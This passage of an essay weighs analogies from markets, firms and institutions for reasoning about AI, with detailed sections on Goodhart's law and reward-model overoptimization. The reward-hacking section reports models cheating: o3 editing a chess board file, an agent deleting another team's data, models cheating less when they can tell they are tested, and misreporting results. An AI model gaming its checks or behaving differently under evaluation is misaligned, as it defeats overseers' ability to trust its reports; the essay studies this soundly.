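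Forced choices also can't show whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model that has to pick one of two outcomes will do so whether it prefers one, is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Thornley's example suggests a better test, in which researchers find pairs of outcomes between which a model chooses about evenly, improve one outcome slightly, and check whether the model now reliably chooses it. If small improvements often made no difference, the model would have preferential gaps, and no utility function would represent its preferences.

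All these theorems have proofs, so whether they apply to a particular AI depends on the first of the four tests, which is whether the system fits the definition. People have to settle that without assuming the behaviour they want to predict. A model may give consistent answers about pairs of outcomes but fail to act on them, in which case a theorem about agents that maximize utility doesn't tell us what it will do.

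## Firms and markets as optimizers and agents

Economists routinely apply the theory of utility maximization to firms, and sometimes to whole economies. Some writers on AI cite companies and markets as existing examples of powerful artificial agents. These arguments often merge three claims, any of which can be true when the other two are false: that a market finds a good allocation of goods, that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized profit, and that a firm or an economy is itself an agent.

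### Traders who bid at random

In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course in which students wrote programs to trade against each other. The students wanted him to enter one too. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy with no memory or learning. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to it.

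In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared markets of business students with markets of programs that made random bids and offers but could not trade at a loss. Each market had 12 traders, who could post a bid or an offer at any time and traded when a bid met an offer. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, whatever price they agree on, and a market's efficiency is its total gain divided by the largest total possible. The students and the programs both reached about 99%. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the programs' result, but didn't find one. According to Ladley's review *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), random programs that could also trade at a loss stayed below 90%.

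A small example shows how random bids can capture most of the possible gains from trade. A seller has one item that costs her £2 to supply, and two buyers value it at £10 and £4, so the possible gains are £8 and £2. Suppose each buyer bids a random amount up to his own value and the higher bid wins. The first buyer bids above £4 in 60% of cases and wins half of the rest, or 80% in all. The average gain is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or £6.80, which is 85% of the maximum. If both buyers bid anywhere up to £10, each wins half the time and the average falls to £5, or 63%. With bids again limited to each buyer's own value, a rival who valued the item at £9 would win more often than the £4 buyer, but selling to him instead of the first buyer would reduce the gain by only £1.

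So the limits on the bids account for much of the result. Gode and Sunder treated these limits as budget constraints that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose them. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the item is worth to her, because only she knows that value. Traders who refuse bad deals are therefore showing a small degree of rationality of their own.

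Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settle down when traders bid at random. In typical trading periods, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. It was 1.74 with a program that learned from past bids which offers others would accept. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, designed a market that kept renewing the traders' opportunities, so that random bidding would not tend to bring prices to equilibrium. Prices still converged when people traded. The efficiency result also depends on how the market is set up. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* traces it to an overlooked assumption about the trading rules, and Ladley reports that efficiency drops when traders can take part in several linked markets.

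Even with these limits, the experiment is a case of optimization without optimizers. Very few of the possible allocations capture 99% of the gains, and the market reached one of them although no trader compared options or tried to earn more. So we can't infer from a market's efficiency that its traders are clever. High efficiency also doesn't mean that the outcome is good for everyone, because efficiency counts only gains to buyers and sellers and leaves out harm to others, such as smoke from a seller's factory.

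### Surviving as if maximizing

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, dropped the assumption that firms maximize profit, arguing that nobody can see far enough ahead to do so. He treated the economy as a mechanism that selects whichever firms happen to suit it. In his example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago by roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the cars will be a day later, even though no driver planned to be there. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) uses the same example to introduce Alchian's idea.

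Alchian said that firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. In 1953, Milton Friedman went further and argued that businesses that behaved very differently from profit maximizers would not last, so economists could treat the survivors as if they maximized profits. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which lie roughly where they would if each leaf deliberately sought sunlight. *One analogy can hide another (2009)* describes how economists who reject maximization and economists who defend it have both claimed Alchian as an ally.

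Sidney Winter, who later developed the theory of routines with Richard Nelson, began to publish objections in 1964. Competition can favour only strategies that some firm already uses. For the profitable strategies to spread, the firms using them have to expand, but their owners may prefer to take the money out. These firms also have to keep doing what made them profitable, which requires something like heredity. New firms keep arriving with untried strategies, so a market always contains some firms whose strategies are far from the best.

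Winter's objection about changing conditions is the most useful for thinking about AI. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of bread reduces a baker's sales by e%. The most profitable price is then

cost × e / (e − 1).

When e is 3, the most profitable price is 1.5 times cost. A baker who has always added 50% to costs, because his father did, charges the same price as a baker who calculates how to maximize profit. If a supermarket opens nearby and e rises to 5, the best price falls to 1.25 times cost. The maximizer lowers her price, while the baker with the habit keeps his and earns about 20% less than he could. Before the supermarket opened, the two methods had survived competition equally well because they produced the same price. Similarly, two possible goals for a trained network can both fit its behaviour so far but lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

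Competition can even eliminate maximizers. Suppose an investor can stake any share of her wealth each year on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking everything each year maximizes her expected wealth, but gives her a 99.4% chance of being bankrupt after ten years. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth each year instead, it will typically grow by about 2% a year. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) compares Alchian's argument with the extreme assumptions of rationality in most economic models, and this example shows how much the two can differ.

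Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, still think economists can make useful predictions by modelling firms as maximizers. That seems right for an old industry in steady conditions. How far the claim extends depends on the second test, whether a mechanism explains the property. Bankruptcy explains why surviving firms cover their costs, but not why they would find the best response to something new.

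### A crowd of rational buyers

Treating a whole economy as one rational agent is harder to justify, even if every person in it is rational. For example, two shoppers, Ann and Bill, might each have £10 and spend it all on apples and bread.

| | Apples £2, bread £1 | Apples £1, bread £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 5 apples | 4 apples, 3 loaves |
| Bill buys | 3 apples, 4 loaves | 5 loaves |
| Together | 8 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 8 loaves |

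Their tastes are odd but consistent. Ann prefers the basket in the second column, which would have cost her £11 at the first prices. Bill prefers the basket in the first column, which would have cost him £11 at the second prices.

If we treat the pair as one shopper with £20, that shopper buys 8 apples and 4 loaves at the first prices, although 4 apples and 8 loaves would have cost only £16. At the second prices, the shopper buys 4 apples and 8 loaves, although the other basket would now have cost only £16. A shopper with stable preferences who prefers more food to less would not make both choices.

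In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu proved that the combined behaviour of rational consumers can take almost any form. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy beyond what they want to sell. When consumers are rational, total excess demand changes without jumps as prices change, stays the same if all prices double, and always has a total value of zero, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Rationality implies nothing else. For any pattern with these three features, some group of rational consumers will produce it, provided all prices are kept away from zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods.

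An economy of rational people can therefore have several equilibria, and prices need not move towards any of them. In 1960, Herbert Scarf had already constructed an economy with three goods whose prices circle the equilibrium forever. These results show what can happen, and real shoppers may be similar enough to avoid the worst cases. If everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, the group does behave like one buyer, but someone has to check that condition. Rationality doesn't automatically carry over between individuals and the group in either direction. Ann and Bill are each rational although their total isn't, and Gode and Sunder's market did well with nearly mindless traders.

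### When an organization is an agent

A company differs from a crowd of shoppers because it can adopt procedures that keep its decisions consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit built their account of group agency around this ability. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks firms, courts and states qualify, because social scientists can't explain what they do without ascribing goals to them. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, since treating them as one agent explains nothing.

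Voting alone won't give a group consistent beliefs. Suppose a company's three directors agree to launch a product if and only if enough people would buy it and the factory can make it on time.

| | Enough buyers? | Factory ready? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or any other, can handle every consistent set of individual opinions, count all members equally, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

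The board has to give something up. It might vote only on the two conditions and let the results decide the launch, but it would then launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. If there were three conditions and each director doubted a different one, the board would launch a product that every director opposed. To predict this board's decisions, we have to follow the reasons it has adopted as a group, because polling the directors about the launch would give the wrong answer.

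List describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social rather than electronic. He uses the comparison mainly to raise a problem about blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet no individual seemed to bear enough responsibility for the result. List expects similar gaps in responsibility when autonomous machines cause harm. He would allow such machines in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality.

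List also points out that a company's actions consist of what its members do, whereas people usually only build an AI system and set it going. This difference matters for control because a company's staff can stop a plan by refusing to carry it out, while an AI system may not need anyone's cooperation.

### Corporations as misaligned AI

Some writers call corporations the first superintelligences. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with us, and thought the risk of robots taking over was very small. *The UFAI among us*, whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", describes companies as AI systems with people as components. The video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* sets out the usual reasoning, which is that corporations outperform individuals at many tasks and pursue profit, which isn't what humanity as a whole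 wants. Some people conclude that corporations need much tighter control, while others conclude that misaligned superintelligence must be tolerable, since we have lived with it for centuries.

Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* by comparing abilities one at a time. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go in 2010 than pick its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between intelligence that is superhuman in speed, in quality or through the number of minds working together, and places corporations closest to the third kind.

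Arithmetic supports Yudkowsky here. If a fifth of a job had to be done one step after another, a thousand workers sharing the rest would finish about five times as fast as one worker, and hiring a million more would hardly help. One worker who thought a thousand times faster would finish the whole job a thousand times faster.

Yudkowsky also doubts that companies pursue profit very single-mindedly. Executives worry about prison and want to go home in the evening, and few employees would go to any lengths to keep their employer in business. Every company faces rivals and governments of similar ability. An AI might run faster than people, improve its own algorithms and work with exact copies of itself, none of which a company can do.

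The fourth test, whether we know which differences would break the inference, decides this comparison and counts against both popular conclusions. Tobacco companies show that an organization can do great harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. But we can't infer from their history how much harm a faster and more unified system would do, and the fact that people survived tobacco companies is no reason to think they would survive such a system.

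### Slow tests of fast learners

The essayist Gwern Branwen groups firms, markets, evolution and machine learning by how they correct mistakes. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he starts with Ronald Coase's puzzle of why firms run on orders from managers if markets allocate resources so well. Gwern answers that a market is "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares what firms offer, but somebody inside a firm has to work out what to offer.

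He suggests that many systems have two levels. A fast inner learner makes decisions and judges them by measures that are quick to collect but may be misleading. A slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, depends on what finally happens. The outer test alone is a very poor way to learn, because a firm that goes bankrupt after millions of decisions gets only one bit of feedback, which doesn't show whether the accountant or the choice of city was to blame. But the test will eventually remove a firm whose internal measures no longer track its profits.

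Researchers at DeepMind used this arrangement to train programs to play a team capture-the-flag video game. Within each match, a program learned quickly from points for events such as picking up a flag. A program can collect points and still lose, so the researchers also ran an outer process over a population of 30 programs. It replaced programs that lost matches with altered copies of those that won, and the alterations included changes to the weights each program gave to different kinds of points. Match results therefore shaped what the programs learned from, although they carried too little information to teach the programs directly.

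Unlike the comparison with corporations, this grouping predicts that the inner measures will drift furthest where the outer test is rare, late or easy to escape. A company with a monopoly can stay inefficient for decades, and Gwern notes how long a large retailer like Sears takes to fail. An outer test corrects a population by eliminating some of its members, so it works only if enough of them survive to carry on. This limit matters a great deal for AI, because an outer test can't be the main safeguard against a mistake that nobody survives.

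### Large models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reject the comparison with agents altogether. They class large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. A price summarizes a vast number of facts about who has what and who wants it, and a language model similarly summarizes an enormous body of text. In their view, someone who asks a model for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

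All such summaries leave things out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few variables that looked stable and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. People can also profit at others' expense from what a summary omits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by two of the same authors, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, gives the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift it into a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

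Farrell and colleagues predict that models will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. They also expect conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it. Comparing models to agents would not suggest any of these predictions. Language models have since proved previously unproved mathematical results, so the prediction about novelty needs qualifying. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since a training program can check an answer and reward it even when no similar text exists. The prediction remains more plausible for an unusual benefit claim or a rare complaint, where nobody checks most of the answers.

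Their claim that large models aren't agents is weaker. Farrell and Shalizi write that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", only products of optimizers. That may be true of a model that recalls its answers, but some trained networks do search internally, and a model with tools changes its plan when an action fails. Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems could be more like agents. They also count states and bureaucracies among the things that people mistake for agents, but List argues that states really are agents. Something that summarizes information for its users can also pursue goals, so it can belong to both categories.

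Suppose a bank lets a language model decide which small businesses get loans. Each grouping directs attention to something different.

| AI grouped with | What to expect at the bank |
|---|---|
| Corporations | The system handles more applications than any person could, while courts and rival banks limit the damage |
| Group agents | Some wrongful refusals for which no employee deserves the blame |
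| Fast learners under slow tests | Lending that looks sound by internal scores until defaults arrive years later |
| Markets and bureaucracies | Errors that fall mainly on unusual businesses, which other banks with the same model also refuse |

All four expectations could be correct, since they concern different properties. The weight each deserves depends on the third test, successful prediction of surprising facts, and so far there is little such evidence for any of them. The expectation about unusual businesses would be among the easiest to check. The bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants the model recommended refusing, and see whether the unusual ones repaid more often than the model had predicted.

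## Goodhart's law in institutions and machine learning

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the thing one cares about, such as the internal score a bank uses to judge its lending. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. Writers on AI often argue from this law. For example, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws lessons for AI from real-world cases where metrics failed. Writers who argue this way assume that a hospital target and a training objective fail for the same reason.

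### From monetary policy to a proverb

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He warned that a pattern in economic data tends to break down once a government relies on it "for control purposes". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that people change their behavior when they know that someone will use the data to control them.

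According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, though *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

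Strathern's familiar wording is also the broadest. Goodhart was writing about statistical relationships that a government tries to exploit, and Campbell about people who corrupt an indicator. Strathern covers any measure and doesn't explain why it fails, so people can apply her sentence to a school or a neural network without saying what went wrong.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail.

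In regressional failure, the proxy contains some error, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for favourable errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, developers can generate a hundred answers and keep the one rated highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. That answer is probably good but overrated.

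Extremal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal correlate over the usual range but not beyond it. A hospital might find that patients who stay five days do better than those who stay eight, and start sending everyone home after one. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers were better. Such a model may rate a ten-page answer above a ten-line one even when the question needs only a sentence.

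In causal failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique can raise their marks without teaching them more of the subject. A reward model may give higher scores to long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A language model can then raise its score by padding its answers without making them more informative.

Adversarial failure needs a second party with different aims. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a 2025 experiment described in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 to win a game against a chess engine that was too strong for it, and o3 edited the file that stored the position of the pieces.

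These mechanisms often occur together. The first two can occur when someone only selects among existing candidates, while the other two require someone to act on the world.

### When a score of 4 means 2

Regressional failure is the easiest to calculate. Suppose candidates' true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate's score is the true value plus independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

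expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise) = score × 1/(1 + 1).

A score of 4 therefore implies an expected true value of 2, because on average half of a high score is luck. Anyone who expected 4 will be disappointed. But a score of 6 implies an expected value of 3, so the highest scorer is still the best choice. People who know how noisy the measure is can halve every score and avoid the disappointment.

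The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the scoring system has a fault that adds 100 points to one candidate in a thousand, regardless of merit. The top 1% of candidates by score then have an average true value of about 1.7. A stricter cutoff of 0.1% selects only candidates who received the extra points, so their average true value is 0. Without the fault, it would have been 2.4.

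A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors have much the same effect as the fault. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold far enough brings the average true value of those who pass back to the average for everyone. If the errors instead have a thin enough tail and candidates' true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the average true value of those who pass grow without limit.

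El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, among the top scorers, higher proxy scores can go with lower true values. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true value, between 0 and 1, plus an error that follows a particular power law, and that candidates need a score of at least 7 to pass. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 6. Errors that large average 10, so such candidates score 11 on average if they pass. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 7, and errors that large average 11.7, so the worse candidates who pass score higher on average.

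El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can be when using a proxy with thick-tailed errors. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. If the errors are normally distributed instead, then by their formula a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 should remain useful until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion. A high correlation in ordinary data therefore doesn't show how selective one can safely be.

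If the true values have a thicker tail than the errors, however, an extreme score is probably due to an extreme true value, and the proxy gets better as selection becomes stricter. A venture capitalist might be in this position if a few companies are worth thousands of times more than the rest and the errors in judging them are modest.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But the theorem that makes light-tailed errors reassuring also requires them to be independent of quality, and they probably aren't. Independence matters because, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang show, stricter selection can make the average result worse without limit if the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

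### Ambulances at eight minutes

From 2001 the English government gave hospitals, and later ambulance services, a public rating of zero to three stars. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a zero rating. For ambulances, the most demanding target was to reach, within eight minutes, 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening.

If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Bevan and Hood report that some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. An official inquiry found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes.

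Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four hours allowed for emergency departments. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

But the targets also seem to have done some good. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only 3 of 32 English services met the eight-minute target in the year ending March 2001, but 26 of 31 met it four years later. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without the star ratings and missed it by wide margins. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one English service reached 75% of calls within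 eight minutes in any of those years.

Since staff had altered some of the records, these figures can't show how much of the improvement was real. Surveys of patients are better evidence because the hospitals didn't write the answers. In 2002/03, 69% of emergency patients said they had been seen within four hours. Two years later 77% said so, while hospitals reported 96%. So waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the hospitals reported. Bevan (2009) also argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

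The ambulance target led to wasted journeys even when staff recorded times accurately. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, call handlers often sent several vehicles to one call to be sure of meeting the target, and one vehicle in four turned back before arriving.

### Over-optimized reward models

Gao and colleagues made the equivalent measurement for reward models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its ratings the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then used these proxies to improve a language model's answers, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy rated highest.

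As they optimized harder, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the second method, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. More exactly, d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

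If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 2 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to 0 when d is 4, but that would mean choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in true value, since the expected true value would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, because optimization pushes the answers beyond the kinds the reward model was trained on. They thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

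*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since measured how often more capable models cheat. In Palisade's experiment, o3 never won fairly, so its high rate of cheating comes from a task with no honest way to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used tasks that models could usually complete honestly. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring system or cross a boundary. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free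 up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a fourth set of figures. They come from an unfinished benchmark that peralice ran on Anthropic's models over a couple of days, and peralice called the results tentative.

| Test | How often models cheated |
|---|---|
| Palisade's chess games, 2025 | o1-preview 36%, o3 88% |
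| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 0%, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% |
| peralice's benchmark, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 30% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

The tests offer different opportunities to cheat, so the rows can't be compared. But within Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers therefore seem able to reduce cheating a great deal, which suggests that it isn't a fixed consequence of training on a proxy.

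A low rate of cheating can also become a target. In one of peralice's environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. So a model that can tell it is being tested may cheat much less in the test than in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in some of its solutions, and peralice at first mistook the graders' correct verdicts for errors.

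### One regularity or several?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) make the strongest attempt to unify these cases in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy worse, though the failure is often only partial. In colonial Hanoi, French officials paid for dead rats, and some people began breeding rats. Dopamine helps the brain mark experiences as worth repeating, but an addictive drug can raise it without benefiting the body. Peahens prefer impressive tails, which can be a sign of health, and this preference favours males that put more resources into their tails.

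Commentaries published with the article raised several objections. One was that words such as "goal" and "agent" mislead when people apply them to physiology and ecology, and that a theory of adaptive control would be more general. Evolution has no goal that peahens choose healthy mates, for example, so it is hard to say what the peacock's tail fails to measure. Another objection was that the count of dead rats in Hanoi was one of many exploitative practices in the colony rather than a faulty proxy. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that a varied and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure less severe. If so, results from an industry with hundreds of firms may not apply to a single model that runs in millions of copies.

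A more basic problem is that regressional failure doesn't involve the pressure that John and colleagues describe. In the example with normal noise, the whole population's scores are as accurate after the selection as before. The chosen candidates disappoint because they were selected for high scores, even though nobody has corrupted the measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* similarly objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this effect and that a definition would have to be very broad to include it. Garrabrant, who proposed the four mechanisms, wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon".

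People also apply the law to outcomes that vary widely in seriousness. A proxy can overstate the actual gains, stop being informative, or lead to harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage at which raising the proxy lowers the true reward, and treats this as an extreme form of the law.

Optimizing a proxy does not always harm the goal it stands for. The error on a network's training data is a proxy for its error on new data, and many large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data very well, although statisticians used to warn that fitting the training data too closely would make predictions worse. In some cases the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit improves, so stopping when it first rises would miss the better result.

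Like "jade", which names two different minerals, "Goodhart's law" is therefore more a shared name for different things than a single regularity. All four mechanisms begin with an imperfect proxy that someone or something optimizes, but this shared feature doesn't determine whether optimization will help, do nothing or cause harm.

### From hospitals to training

The second test, whether a mechanism or a proof explains the result, determines what carries over from a school or hospital to a neural network. Each of the four mechanisms has to pass this test separately.

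The calculation for regressional failure applies to anything that meets its assumptions. The hospital with the best survival rate this year will probably do less well next year, and the answer a reward model rates highest will probably be worse than its rating. But the size of the drop depends on the noise in each measure, so researchers can't use a study of hospitals to calculate it for a reward model. They also have to check for heavy tails in each case.

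Extremal failure supports a weaker prediction. A hospital target that fails at extreme values is a reason to test a reward model on answers unlike those in its training data, but it doesn't show where the reward model will fail, because that depends on what the model has learned. Gao and colleagues could predict their curve only by measuring reward models.

Causal failure carries over from institutions to machine learning when the two systems have the same causal structure. Drilling pupils in the technique for a particular exam raises their marks on it but not their knowledge of the subject. If training teaches a model the format of a benchmark, its score on that benchmark should rise while its scores on differently designed tests stay about the same. Developers can check for this by keeping some tests out of training, just as patient surveys were used to check hospitals' own records.

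The comparison is most specific for adversarial failure. Ambulance staff could change the times their managers judged them by, and a coding agent can often change the tests that determine its reward. In both cases, cheating should become more common when honest success is hard and cheating is easy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. In *Countdown-Code*, models began to cheat at about the time their true performance stopped improving or started to fall. But the models that learned to cheat cheated less often on a harder set of programming problems, probably because it was also harder to cheat successfully on them.

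This comparison would have failed in 2022. The ambulance records already showed that people will manipulate a measure when they can, but the language models that Gao and colleagues studied were too weak to do so. The inference depends on whether the system can find a way to change its own score, and by 2025 some models could. Even then, nobody could have predicted from the ambulance records how often a model would cheat. Some health service staff voluntarily reported their own failures and others never altered their figures, but Bevan and Hood feared that these people would start gaming the targets too once they learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. Training can similarly make a model cheat more, by rewarding it each time it cheats successfully. But a developer that notices the cheating can change the reward and retrain the model, an option a health minister doesn't have with an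 ambulance crew.

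## The record of earlier unifying frameworks

The attempt to explain dead rats, dopamine and peacock tails with one theory of proxies follows much broader attempts at unification. Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed several general sciences that would cover machines, living things and societies. Most started from mathematics that people still use, but their supporters then promised much more than could be done with it.

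### Feedback and growth curves

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the first of these sciences in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures its own error and uses the measurement to correct itself. Suppose a hand reaching for a glass is 10 cm off target, and each correction moves it by g times the error. Then

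next error = (1 − g) × error.

If g is 0.5, the error falls to 5 cm and then 2.5 cm. If g is 2.2, the hand overshoots to 12 cm on the other side, then 14.4 cm on the first side, and the swings keep growing. During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on anti-aircraft guns, which can overcorrect in this way. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever did the same. He answered at once that some patients with damage to the cerebellum have hands that are steady at rest but swing more and more widely as they reach for something.

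The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who later helped prove the good regulator theorem, added an exact limit on control. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, a regulator that faces 12 disturbances with 4 responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/4, or 3. The limit holds for any regulator that meets this condition, but applying it requires a list of the disturbances and responses, which is much easier to make for a boiler than for a government.

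Some anthropologists and psychiatrists hoped that cybernetics would become a general science of mind and society. Gregory Bateson, for example, published a cybernetic theory of alcoholism in which the drinker is in an escalating contest with the bottle. Wiener was more cautious because he doubted that social statistics covered long enough periods of steady conditions for the mathematics to apply. Engineers still use feedback theory to control aircraft and factories, and physiologists use it to study blood sugar, but few call this cybernetics.

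General systems theory aimed even wider. Its founder, the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, pointed out that the same equations turn up in unrelated fields. One is the logistic equation,

x′ = rx(1 − x/K),

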